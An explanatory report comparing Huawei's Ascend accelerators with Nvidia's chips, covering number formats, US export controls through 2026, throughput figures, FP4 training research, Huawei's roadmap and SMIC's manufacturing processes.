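# Chinese and leading-edge AI accelerators compared, and what the gap means for domestic training clusters

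## What an AI accelerator is and who makes them

An AI accelerator is a chip package that does the matrix arithmetic of AI models. Developers join thousands of these packages into clusters to train large models, and use more of them to run the models afterwards. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading accelerators. The main Chinese designer is Huawei, a maker of telecommunications equipment and phones, whose accelerators are called Ascend. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced accelerators and much of what is needed to make them, so Chinese laboratories have a growing reason to train on Chinese chips. Several properties of the hardware determine how far those chips fall short of Nvidia's and how large a training cluster China can build from them.

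A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in tables, or matrices. Running the model means multiplying the weights by incoming numbers and adding up the products, billions of times. Training does the same and adds roughly twice as much arithmetic to work out how to adjust each weight. An ordinary processor core does a handful of these multiplications at a time, while an accelerator has many thousands of small circuits that do them in parallel.

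### Inside the package

"Chip" can mean either one piece of silicon (a die) or the finished package that holds several. A comparison of Huawei and Nvidia by the research group Epoch AI treats logic and memory as an AI accelerator's two core components. The logic die contains the arithmetic units. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) stores the weights and intermediate results and moves them in and out of the logic die. HBM consists of stacked dies of DRAM, the working memory of ordinary computers.

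HBM is fast largely because it sits close to the logic dies. Thousands of tiny wires connect each memory stack to the logic, far more than a circuit board could carry, so the manufacturer mounts the dies and stacks together on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon that contains only dense copper wiring.

The interposer also helps designers work around a limit on die size. Chipmakers cannot make a logic die much larger than about 850 mm², so designers who want more computing power in one package must connect several dies side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell generation combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, also has two logic dies.

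Not every accelerator uses HBM. Epoch AI infers from a purported photograph of Huawei's newer Ascend 950PR that the chip uses something closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory, because the memory modules are too far from the compute dies for HBM wiring. The chip's published bandwidth, half that of the 910C, is consistent with this inference.

The last component is the set of links to other chips, since no large model is trained on a single chip. The memory on Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, delivers 8 TB/s. The fast network inside its 72-chip rack carries 0.9 TB/s per chip in each direction, and the network between racks carries 0.1 TB/s, so bandwidth falls by about a factor of nine at each step. The group of chips on the fastest network is called the scale-up domain, and engineers try to keep the heaviest traffic inside it.

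### Peak throughput and number formats

Peak throughput is the most arithmetic a chip could do per second if every unit were busy on every tick of the clock:

$$\text{peak throughput} = \text{multiply-add units} \times 2 \times \text{clock rate}$$

A multiplication and an addition count as two operations. A hypothetical chip with 100,000 units, each doing one multiplication and one addition per cycle at 2 GHz, would therefore have a peak of 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or 0.4 PFLOPS (one PFLOPS is 10^15 per second). Real workloads fall short of the peak because units wait for data from memory or other chips.

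Some chips can skip part of the work when a matrix has zeros in a set pattern, and vendors often print a second, larger "sparse" figure that applies only in that case. The "dense" figure counts every operation and is the safer one to compare.

Throughput also depends on how many bits each number occupies. Fewer bits mean coarser rounding. Take 2.7 × 1.3, which is exactly 3.51, and round both inputs to the nearest value that common 16-, 8- and 4-bit floating-point formats can hold:

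| Format | 2.7 becomes | 1.3 becomes | Product | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 2.6992 | 1.2998 | 3.508 | −0.04% |
| FP8 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 3.4375 | −2.1% |
| FP4 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | +28% |

A single 4-bit multiplication is too inaccurate to be useful, because the usual FP4 format has only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. But a model adds up thousands of products at a time, so many of the errors cancel. Chips also store a shared scale factor for each small block of numbers, which fits the few available values to the range of that block. Training has generally needed more precision than inference, so a chip's 4-bit performance figure is a better guide to running a model than to training one.

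Lower-precision numbers let a chip calculate faster and use less memory. Multipliers for shorter numbers need much less circuitry, so halving the bits usually lets designers fit at least twice as many operations into each clock cycle. The Ascend 950, for example, goes from 1 PFLOPS in FP8 to 2 in FP4. Memory use falls in proportion to the number of bits. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB in FP16, which is more than the 950PR's 128 GB, but 70 GB in FP8 and 35 GB in FP4.

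Comparing one chip's FP4 figure with another's FP8 figure therefore overstates the first chip's relative speed by a factor of about two. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that began the US Commerce Department's current chip controls, puts the formats on one scale by multiplying dense throughput in TOPS (10^12 operations per second) by the number of bits. A chip with 300 TOPS at 16 bits and one with 600 TOPS at 8 bits both score 4,800. Later rules call such a score total processing performance (TPP). Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, does roughly 2,000 TOPS at 8 bits and so scores about 16,000; the Ascend 950 scores about 8,000.

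### Training and inference

Pre-training is the first and usually the longest stage of making a language model. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, and the training software adjusts the weights after each batch. All the chips in the cluster have to exchange results continually, so the links between them matter as much as the chips.

Post-training shapes the pre-trained model's behaviour with example answers, human preferences and tasks whose results a program can check. On the checkable tasks, the model writes long attempts before its weights change, so a good part of post-training is inference.

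Inference is running the finished model for a user, and it has two stages. In prefill, the model processes the prompt's tokens in parallel, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches from memory. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and for every token the chip has to read the weights again, along with stored intermediate results from the earlier tokens (the KV cache). Decode therefore depends mostly on memory bandwidth. Huawei designed two versions of its 2026 flagship to suit these different demands, the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for work that needs more bandwidth.

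### Designers and foundries

The main accelerator designers outsource production of their logic dies to foundries, companies that make chips for others. A memory manufacturer supplies the HBM, and the foundry or a specialist packaging company assembles the parts. A country that wants to make accelerators entirely at home therefore needs at least three kinds of domestic supplier.

Nvidia, AMD and Google rely on the Taiwanese company TSMC, the leading foundry, to manufacture their chips. AMD's accelerators are the Instinct series. Google designs the TPU, largely for its own data centres and cloud customers. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of the world's HBM.

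China's leading foundry is SMIC, and its largest memory manufacturer is CXMT, which has only recently begun to make HBM in quantity. Huawei is SMIC's most important accelerator customer. The other Chinese designers include Cambricon, a specialist in AI chips; Kunlunxin, the search company Baidu's chip business; T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit; Hygon, which also makes server processors; and Moore Threads and Biren, two younger companies that design graphics processors. These companies now depend mostly on SMIC too, although several used foreign foundries for earlier chips. Chinese designers seldom name their foundry in public. The others also compete with Huawei for domestic HBM.

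A "Chinese chip" can be a Chinese design with foreign parts inside. TSMC made the first Ascend 910, from 2019. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei’s Ascend and Kunpeng progress* reports that sanctions then forced the later generations onto SMIC's production lines. But according to Epoch AI, a teardown of a 910C found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung or SK Hynix, and Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both. The two accounts can both be true if SMIC made some of the dies and TSMC many of the others, but the teardown is stronger evidence, so the 910C is a poor guide to what China can manufacture alone. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 950 to depend much more on SMIC.

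### US export controls since October 2022

The US restricted Huawei before it introduced the broader rules. In 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended US jurisdiction to any company in the world that used American technology or equipment to make chips for Huawei (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). Foundries everywhere use American equipment, so this cut off Huawei's legal route to TSMC.

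The October 2022 rule covered all of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence for accelerators that had both a score of at least 4,800 and a total bandwidth to other chips of at least 600 GB/s. Officials would review most applications with a presumption of denial. The rule also restricted chipmaking equipment and Americans' help with advanced chip production in China.

The rule covered only chips that met both the performance and link-speed thresholds, so Nvidia cut the link speed to 400 GB/s on the A800 and H800, which it made for China. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, used the H800 for its language model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from November 2023, closed this route. According to a summary in the National Law Review (2023), the main change was to drop the link test and require a licence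 for a chip that exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new one for performance density, which is throughput relative to die area. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has much lower arithmetic throughput than the H100 but keeps fast memory.

Over the same years, the US tightened controls on lithography tools, the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. The most advanced tools use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and older ones use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). The controls came to cover EUV machines and some DUV machines. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US government negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan, where the main manufacturers are based, to align their rules.

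The first controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a product took effect on 2 December 2024, with compliance due by 31 December for most provisions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024). ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* puts the threshold at a bandwidth above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. A stack of 100 mm² would cross that at 200 GB/s, and each of the eight stacks on a B300 supplies about 1,000 GB/s.

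In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for foundries and packaging companies to make on their customers. CRS reports that Huawei and other Chinese firms had worked around US controls through unlisted companies. Foundries had to presume that an advanced logic chip was a restricted data-centre chip unless they could show otherwise. In May the bureau warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US controls because Huawei had developed them in breach of those controls.

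By contrast, the US eased restrictions on Nvidia's own sales to China during 2025, after first tightening them. The Trump administration initially required a licence for the H20, then in August approved sales of it and AMD's MI308 to China on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, again in exchange for a payment to the government (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026).

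The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law on 15 January 2026. Officials now review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 is under both limits, but the B300 exceeds the TPP limit, at about 54,000 based on its FP4 figure. A seller may ship to China no more than half as much of a product as it has shipped to US customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test each shipment. Chips from Taiwan must therefore enter the United States first, and a new 25% import duty would presumably apply, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

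The latest change took effect on 19 November 2026 and covers rented computing. Chinese companies had been able to use advanced chips in other countries' data centres without importing any. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule aims to close that route. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying controlled chips needs a licence if they know that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. That is about 750 H100s, at 16,000 TPP each. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,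 Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

The same rule also affects Chinese designers who still want to use a foreign foundry. An April amendment by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) lists three ways to overcome the presumption about advanced logic chips before November: the designer could have the bureau's approval, the designer could count as "authorized" under set criteria, or an approved packaging company could be involved. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that designers from China and a number of other countries must now generally be approved or authorized themselves. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), only designers headquartered in Taiwan or in certain groups of countries, which do not include China, can be authorized. A Chinese company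 that wants TSMC to make an advanced logic chip therefore needs individual approval from Washington, and its practical alternative without that approval is SMIC.

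## Peak low-precision throughput, chip by chip

The table lists the peak dense throughput of the main accelerators in PFLOPS. A dash means the chip does not natively support the format, so it can only process such numbers at the speed of a wider format. Ranges cover versions of the same chip that run at different speeds.

| Chip | On sale from | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 2022 | 0.38 | – | – |
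| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024–25 | 0.75 | – | – |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | March 2026 | 0.43–0.49 | 0.80–0.92 | 1.56–1.78 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | 0.43–0.55 | 0.80–1.03 | 1.56–2.01 |
| Biren BR100 | 2022, never in volume | 1.02 | – | – |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 0.99 | 1.98 | – |
| Nvidia H200 | announced late 2023 | 0.99 | 1.98 | – |
| Google Ironwood (TPU v7) | late 2025 | 2.3 | 4.6 | – |
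| Nvidia B300 | Q4 2025 | 2.25–2.5 | 4.5–5 | 13.5–15 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Q4 2026 | 4 | 17.5 | 35 |

Most of the Chinese rows are Huawei's because, according to Epoch AI, it has the largest share of China's market among domestic designers. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives the figures for the 910B, the 910C and the BR100. The BR100 was rated slightly faster than the H100, which came out in the same year. But Biren never made the BR100 in large numbers, because US restrictions cut the company off from TSMC's wafers.

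Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, has collected the figures for both Ascend 950 chips from Huawei's white paper. The 950DT, the training version, is only now arriving. Huawei Cloud scheduled a commercial Ascend 950 cluster service for 30 September in China and 30 November elsewhere, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). The first cluster of 950DTs began operating in mid-November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026).

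### Traps in the published figures

Press tables often mix sparse and dense figures. The table in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* lists sparse FP8 figures for the H200 (4 PFLOPS) and B300 (10 PFLOPS), which are double their dense figures, alongside dense figures for the Ascend and Rubin chips. On dense figures, Huawei's Ascend 960DT, due in 2027 with 2 PFLOPS, is level with the H200 in FP8, although the article concludes that it will have half the throughput. Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as the B300 in dense FP8, but the table's mixed figures give a ratio of 1.75. The table also lists the B300's FP4 throughput as 15 PFLOPS sparse and 20 dense. These two figures must be reversed, since skipping calculations cannot make a chip slower.

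Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* leaves the FP8 and FP4 columns empty for the 910C, which supports neither format. The chip can store a model's weights in 8 bits to save memory, but it has to do the arithmetic at its 16-bit speed.

Sources disagree on the 910C's 16-bit speed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that Huawei had cut the chip's specifications back to those of the 910B, possibly because of manufacturing problems. But Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote speech for Huawei, put a system of 384 910Cs at up to 300 PFLOPS, or 0.78 PFLOPS per chip, about twice the 910B's figure.

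The 950PR went on sale in March 2026 in a card called the Atlas 350. TrendForce reported Huawei's claim that the card delivers 1.56 PFLOPS in FP4, roughly 2.8 times as much as Nvidia's H20. The H20 is from the same generation as the H100 and has no FP4 units, so Huawei must have compared its FP4 figure with the H20's throughput in another format.

Huawei had also promised 2 PFLOPS for the 950PR, but Lockwood's figures show that it falls short because some of its cores are switched off. The 950 design has 36 cores, each with one matrix unit and two vector units (which do simpler arithmetic on lists of numbers). Huawei sells the chip with different numbers of cores switched on, a common way to use dies that have a few defects. The Atlas 350 uses a 28-core version, which does 1.56 PFLOPS, and the better 950PR has 32 cores and does 1.78. Only the 950DT, with all 36 cores, reaches 2 PFLOPS.

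Most buyers of the 950DT may not get 36 cores either. Huawei lists 114.1 PFLOPS in FP4 for a 64-chip cabinet of its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, or 1.78 per chip. Its eight-chip Atlas 650E server has 12.48 PFLOPS, or 1.56 per chip. These per-chip figures almost exactly match the 32-core and 28-core versions, respectively. Huawei may be keeping the full version for other products, or have too few perfect dies to sell it widely.

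There is one more oddity in Huawei's figures, though its effect is small. They add the vector units' throughput to that of the matrix units, while Nvidia counts only matrix units. The published numbers are enough to separate the two. Let *m* be the matrix units' FP16 throughput in TFLOPS (thousandths of a PFLOPS) and *v* the vector units' contribution. The matrix units double their speed with each halving of the bits, and the vector contribution stays fixed. For the 36-core 950DT:

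$$m + v = 547, \qquad 2m + v = 1{,}034$$

So *m* is 487 and *v* is 60, which predicts 4 × 487 + 60 = 2,008 TFLOPS in FP4. Huawei's figure is 2,007. Without the vector units, the chip does 0.97 PFLOPS in FP8 and 1.95 in FP4.

### Converting chips to a common scale

Analysts who want to add up different chips usually convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI divides a chip's dense FP8 throughput by the H100's 1,979 TFLOPS. If the chip has no FP8, it divides the FP16 throughput by the H100's 989. For the best 950DT and the 910C, that gives:

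$$\text{950DT: } \frac{1{,}034}{1{,}979} = 0.52 \qquad\qquad \text{910C: } \frac{752}{989} = 0.76$$

The older 910C therefore counts for almost 50% more than the newer 950DT. This is fair for 16-bit work, where the 910C is faster on paper because Huawei gave the 950 much smaller logic dies. But in FP8 training, the 910C still does only 752 TFLOPS, compared with 1,979 for an H100, so it is worth 0.38 of an H100. The 950DT is the better chip for FP8 by a wide margin. Any estimate of China's total compute in H100e that includes many 910Cs is therefore too high for FP8 work.

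The US export rules use total processing performance (TPP) instead. Where a chip's formats give different scores, the highest counts:

| Chip | FP16 × 16 | FP8 × 8 | FP4 × 4 | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 12,032 | – | – | 12,032 |
| Ascend 950DT | 8,752 | 8,272 | 8,028 | 8,752 |

The 950DT's three TPP scores are close because halving the bits roughly doubles the speed, so their product barely changes. Without the vector units, the scores would be almost identical, at about 7,800. An H100 scores 15,832, so the 910C is at 0.76 of an H100 by TPP and the 950DT is at 0.55, much the same as by Epoch AI's method.

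The B300's TPP, which is based on its FP4 throughput, is 3.4 times the H100's, but the chip equals only 2.3 H100e when measured by FP8 throughput.

### Why the gap is wider in FP4

Nvidia sells the B300 in versions with different power limits. The slower one does about 4.5 PFLOPS in FP8 and 13.5 in FP4, and the faster one does 5 and 15. The 950 does about 1 PFLOPS in FP8 and 2 in FP4, so the B300 is 4.5 to 5 times as fast in FP8 and 6.75 to 7.5 times as fast in FP4. Epoch AI's figure of 6.75 comes from the slower B300.

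The difference comes from 4-bit arithmetic. Going from FP8 to FP4 doubles the throughput of Huawei's 950, which is the usual gain, but triples that of Nvidia's B300. Nvidia expected heavy demand for 4-bit inference and gave FP4 extra circuitry, leaving less for the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use for simulations.

These gaps also apply only to a 950 with all its cores. The slower B300 is 7.6 times as fast in FP4 as the chips in Huawei's 64-chip cabinet and 8.7 times as fast as those in the eight-chip server.

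### When an FP4 figure matters for training

FP4 throughput is useful for inference once a developer can compress the finished model to 4 bits without losing too much accuracy. Training in FP4 is harder because the software also has to round the gradients, which determine how far each weight moves. Many gradients are tiny and a few are very large. When a block of numbers shares one scale factor, a single large value sets the scale and most of the others round to zero. The errors feed into every later update, and in bad cases the run diverges, meaning that the model gets worse as it trains.

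In *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs*, Huawei researchers Taghian, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better 4-bit format helps by comparing three formats that differ mainly in how they store scale factors. MXFP4, an industry standard, uses one coarse scale for every 32 numbers, while Nvidia's NVFP4 uses a finer scale for every 16. Huawei's HiFloat4 uses one main scale for every 64 numbers, plus two layers of small corrections for groups within that block.

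The researchers trained three models on 50 billion tokens each, once in each 4-bit format and once in BF16, a 16-bit format used as the baseline. They used FP4 for every linear layer (the large multiplications by weights) except those at the model's input and output. The results are the increases in final loss over the baseline, where loss measures how badly a model predicts text.

| Model | Share of compute in FP4 | HiFloat4 | NVFP4 | MXFP4 |
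|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPangu-1B | 80% | +1.25% | +1.26% | +1.75% |
| Llama3-8B | 77% | +0.85% | +0.99% | +1.44% |
| Qwen3-MoE-30B | 96% | +0.88% | +0.99% | +1.55% |

HiFloat4 and NVFP4 performed too similarly to rank. Only the smallest model had repeat runs, and Taghian and colleagues do not rely on the small difference between the formats. Their stronger result is that HiFloat4 needs fewer supporting techniques to perform at its best. It needed only one, a transform that spreads large values across a block before rounding, while MXFP4 and NVFP4 each needed three. NVFP4 also diverged without an extra scale factor for the whole matrix. These techniques run at higher precision and take up some of the time that FP4 saves.

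It would be a mistake to read this as evidence that Ascend chips can already train quickly in FP4. The experiments ran on 910B chips, which have no FP4 units. The software rounded the numbers to 4 bits and then did the multiplications in BF16. That is a sound way to measure accuracy, but it gives no information about speed. The 950 also lacks native HiFloat4, which Xu announced for the 960. The 950's 2 PFLOPS are in MXFP4, the format that did worst on all three models. (Taghian and colleagues write that no Ascend chip yet supports MXFP4 natively either, but Huawei's product pages list it for the 950DT.)

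Huawei's runs were also short. Nvidia tested its published recipe for NVFP4 training on a 12-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion tokens, 200 times as many as Huawei used. As Taghian and colleagues describe that work, Nvidia kept about 15% of the linear layers at higher precision because training diverged when every layer used FP4. Some instabilities appeared only late in long runs, and the loss gap grew with the number of tokens, so Huawei's gap of about 1% probably understates the gap in a full-length run. However, Huawei's study put nearly every linear layer in FP4, which made it a harsher test of NVFP4 than Nvidia's own recipe.

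Even where FP4 training works, it does not double the speed of FP8 training. Suppose that 77% of the computation can use the lower-precision format, as with the Llama model, and the rest stays in 16 bits. If the 16-bit version takes one unit of time and arithmetic is the only limit, the times on a 950 are roughly:

$$\text{FP8: } \frac{0.77}{2} + 0.23 = 0.615 \qquad\qquad \text{FP4: } \frac{0.77}{4} + 0.23 = 0.423$$

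FP4 is then 1.45 times as fast as FP8, or 1.86 times as fast when 96% of the computation is in FP4, as with the Qwen model. These figures exclude the time that the stabilising aids take.

The higher loss also offsets part of the gain, and a rough calculation suggests that part could be large. Suppose a model's loss is 2.2, of which more compute could remove 0.5, and this removable part is proportional to compute to the power of −0.15, a typical value in published scaling laws. A 1% gap is 0.022, or 4.4% of the removable part, so closing it would take about 1.33 times as much compute (1.044^(1/0.15)). For the Llama model, that would cancel most of the advantage over FP8, assuming that FP8 itself loses nothing. The result depends heavily on the assumed numbers, but a 1% loss gap is clearly not negligible when the gain is less than a factor of two.

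FP8 is still the fairer basis for comparing Huawei with Nvidia on pre-training. FP4 matters more for post-training, which involves a large share of inference. Taghian and colleagues regard FP4 training during post-training as unexplored.

### The gap as a ratio and as a lag

People commonly measure how far Huawei is behind Nvidia as a ratio or a lag. The ratio compares the throughput of the two companies' best chips on one date. The lag is the time between Nvidia's first chip to reach a given throughput and Huawei's first chip to reach it. The gap can shrink by one measure while growing by the other.

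In the autumn of 2026, Nvidia's fastest FP8 chip was about 5 times as fast as the 950. Rubin raises that ratio to about 17 once it ships, but it doesn't change Huawei's time lag, which depends on when Nvidia passed the 950's level, years earlier. The lag grows by a month for every month that Huawei ships nothing faster, even if Nvidia ships nothing new either.

Epoch AI puts the 950 four years behind, since it reaches the market in 2026 with half the FP8 throughput of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Four years is a lower bound, because the H100 was Nvidia's first chip with FP8 and there is no earlier one to compare with the 950. In FP16, the best 950DT reaches 0.55 PFLOPS, which is between Nvidia's A100 of 2020 (0.31) and the H100 (0.99).

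The ratio had looked much better for Huawei a year before. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman compared the 910C with Nvidia's B200, the predecessor of the B300, and found that the B200 had 3 times the FP16 throughput. The gap had been about 10 times in 2018, so they concluded that Chinese hardware was catching up in specifications. The B300, however, has 4.1 to 4.6 times the FP16 throughput of the best 950DT. The FP16 gap widened partly because Huawei designed the 950 for 8-bit and 4-bit formats and let its FP16 throughput fall below the 910C's.

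### Huawei's roadmap to 2029

In September 2025, Xu announced the Ascend 960 for the end of 2027, with 2 PFLOPS in FP8 and 4 in FP4, and the 970 for the end of 2028, with double those figures. A year later, Huawei split the 960 into two versions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. The 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and the 960PR follows in the third quarter with twice the planned FP4 throughput.

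The table sets the new plan against Rubin. The last two columns divide Rubin's throughput by the Ascend chip's.

| Chip | Target | FP8 (PFLOPS) | FP4 (PFLOPS) | Gap to Rubin, FP8 | Gap to Rubin, FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | 1 | 2 | 17.5× | 17.5× |
| Ascend 960DT | Q1 2027 | 2 | 4 | 8.75× | 8.75× |
| Ascend 960PR | Q3 2027 | 2 | 8 | 8.75× | 4.4× |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 4.9× | 2.5× |
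| Ascend 980 (preliminary) | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 2.4× | 1.25× |

Epoch AI's widely quoted forecast is that the gap will reach 17.5 times in 2027. Dividing Rubin's 35 PFLOPS by the 950's 2 gives that ratio, and under the old schedule the 950 would have been Huawei's best chip for most of the year. Comparing a Rubin Ultra with twice Rubin's throughput to a 960 with 4 PFLOPS also gives 17.5. Neither pairing fits 2027 now, because the 960DT should arrive in the first quarter of 2027 and Epoch AI notes reports that Nvidia's denser Rubin Ultra systems have slipped to 2028. If both companies keep to their current dates, the gap will be about 17.5 times for a few months around the end of 2026 and then fall to 8.75.

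The 4.4-fold gap for the 960PR understates Nvidia's lead in inference. Nvidia gives Rubin two FP4 figures, 35 PFLOPS for training and 50 for inference. The 4.4-fold gap uses the training figure, which is the safer default because it is exactly twice Rubin's FP8 figure, as one would expect of a plain dense rate. But Tom's Hardware describes the 960PR's 8 PFLOPS as an inference figure, so the matching comparison is 50 to 8, or 6.25 times. For training in FP8, the 960PR is no faster than the 960DT.

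Huawei might also sell the 960 mainly in cut-down versions, as it appears to be doing with the 950. If a typical 960DT had 78% of the announced throughput, like the 28-core 950, Rubin would have about 11 times its throughput.

The revision barely helps training in later years either. Huawei raised the 970's FP4 target from 8 PFLOPS to 14 but lowered its FP8 target from 4 to 3.6. FP4 throughput therefore grows sevenfold from the 950 to the 970, while FP8 throughput grows only 3.6-fold. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI a week after the announcement, attributes part of the sevenfold gain to a design that gets more calculations out of the same silicon by favouring low-precision formats.

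Epoch AI's median estimate for Rubin Ultra is 38 PFLOPS in FP4, with a range from one to two times Rubin's level. The median is 2.7 times the throughput of the 970, due in 2028, and the range is 2.5 to 5 times. Epoch AI also expects Nvidia's next generation, Feynman, in 2028, with at least two stacked layers of logic. The 980 will therefore have to compete with Feynman in 2029. The table's last row shows only that the 980 should come close in FP4 to a chip Nvidia launched three years earlier.

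Huawei's new roadmap puts it about three years behind Nvidia in FP4 and about four years behind in FP8. Epoch AI had expected the 970, then planned at 8 PFLOPS in FP4, to be the first Ascend chip to come near the B200 of late 2024, a delay of four years. The 960PR is now due to reach 8 PFLOPS in the third quarter of 2027, which cuts the delay to less than three years. The 970's new FP4 target of 14 PFLOPS is about level with the B300, which came out some three years earlier. In FP8, the 960DT would match the H100 more than four years after the H100's launch, and the 970 would still fall short of the B300's 4.5 to 5 PFLOPS. The 980 would be the first Huawei chip to pass that level, in 2029, about four years after the B300. Somala and Bye, who had seen the new roadmap, still expect Huawei to stay around four years behind until 2030, which fits the FP8 figures better than the FP4 ones.

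## What the process node limits and what it does not

Huawei's roadmap depends on what SMIC can manufacture without EUV lithography. The process node limits only how many transistors fit on each square millimetre of silicon and how much energy they use. It does not fix die size, the number of dies in a package or how designers use the transistors, and these explain more of Huawei's present gap with Nvidia than density does. The common summary that China is stuck at 7 nm while Nvidia is moving to 3 nm omits these factors.

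### Node names and transistor density

A node's name used to refer to a real dimension of the transistor, but now it only labels a process generation. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone chip made on N+3, SMIC's most advanced process in mass production. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, they call N+3 a 7 nm process, although neighbouring transistor gates are 57 nm apart and the closest wires are 32.5 nm apart. According to TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, N+3 falls well short of commercial 5 nm processes, although others have called it 5 nm.

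A single physical dimension is also an unreliable way to compare processes. N+3's tightest wires are closer together than those in Intel's Panther Lake laptop chips, which are spaced at 36 nm, yet Intel's 18A process can fit about 60% more transistors into the same area.

Ahmad and Wagner compare processes by the area of two standard circuits, a simple logic gate (weighted 60%) and a flip-flop, which stores one bit (weighted 40%). The result is a density in millions of transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²). Real chips are less dense because they also need memory, wiring and input/output circuits. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 mm², or 98 MTr/mm², on a process that could hold about 140 MTr/mm².

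| Process | Accelerators | Density (MTr/mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | SMIC-made Ascend 910B and 910C dies | about 93 |
| SMIC N+3 | Ascend 950, 960 | 113 |
| SMIC N+4 (projected) | probably Ascend 970 | about 138 |
| TSMC 4 nm class | Nvidia H100, B300 | about 138–146 |
| TSMC N3P | Nvidia Rubin | 224 |
| TSMC A16 | Nvidia Feynman | over 250 |

The N+2 figure is derived from Ahmad and Wagner's measurements, which show that N+2's basic circuits take up 22% more area than N+3's. The N+4 figure is their projection of what SMIC could plausibly do next. It matches the density of TSMC's N5, which went into production in 2020. TSMC's 4 nm class refines N5 and is up to 6% denser. The N3P figure comes from Epoch AI, which expects two stacked layers of A16 to exceed 500 MTr/mm², implying more than 250 for one layer.

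TSMC's process for the B300 has only about a 25% advantage over SMIC's N+3. The advantage rises to a factor of two with the process for Rubin, and Epoch AI expects it to stay near two as both foundries adopt newer processes.

Huawei calculates transistor density differently, and credits its N+3 phone chip with 155 MTr/mm², about 1.37 times Ahmad and Wagner's figure for the process. Comparing Huawei's densities directly with TSMC's figures in the table therefore overstates Huawei's position by more than a third.

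### Repeated patterning

Lithography machines shine light through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. SMIC's best machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm and pass it through a film of water to sharpen the image. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so it can print finer patterns in fewer steps, as Kwang and Lee explain in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*

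A single DUV exposure can print lines about 80 nm apart at best. N+3 needs some lines 32 nm apart, so SMIC has to build them from coarser ones. Ahmad and Wagner infer the following sequence for the fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry a transistor's current:

1. Print temporary lines 128 nm apart.
2. Coat them with a thin film, then etch the film away everywhere except on the sides of each line.
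3. Remove the temporary lines. Each leaves two narrow walls behind, so the walls are 64 nm apart.
4. Treat the walls as new temporary lines and repeat the coating, etching and removal. The walls are now 32 nm apart.
5. Use them as a stencil to etch the silicon.

Engineers call this self-aligned quadruple patterning, because one printed line becomes four. SMIC also appears to use it for N+3's lowest wiring layer, and double patterning for the two layers above it.

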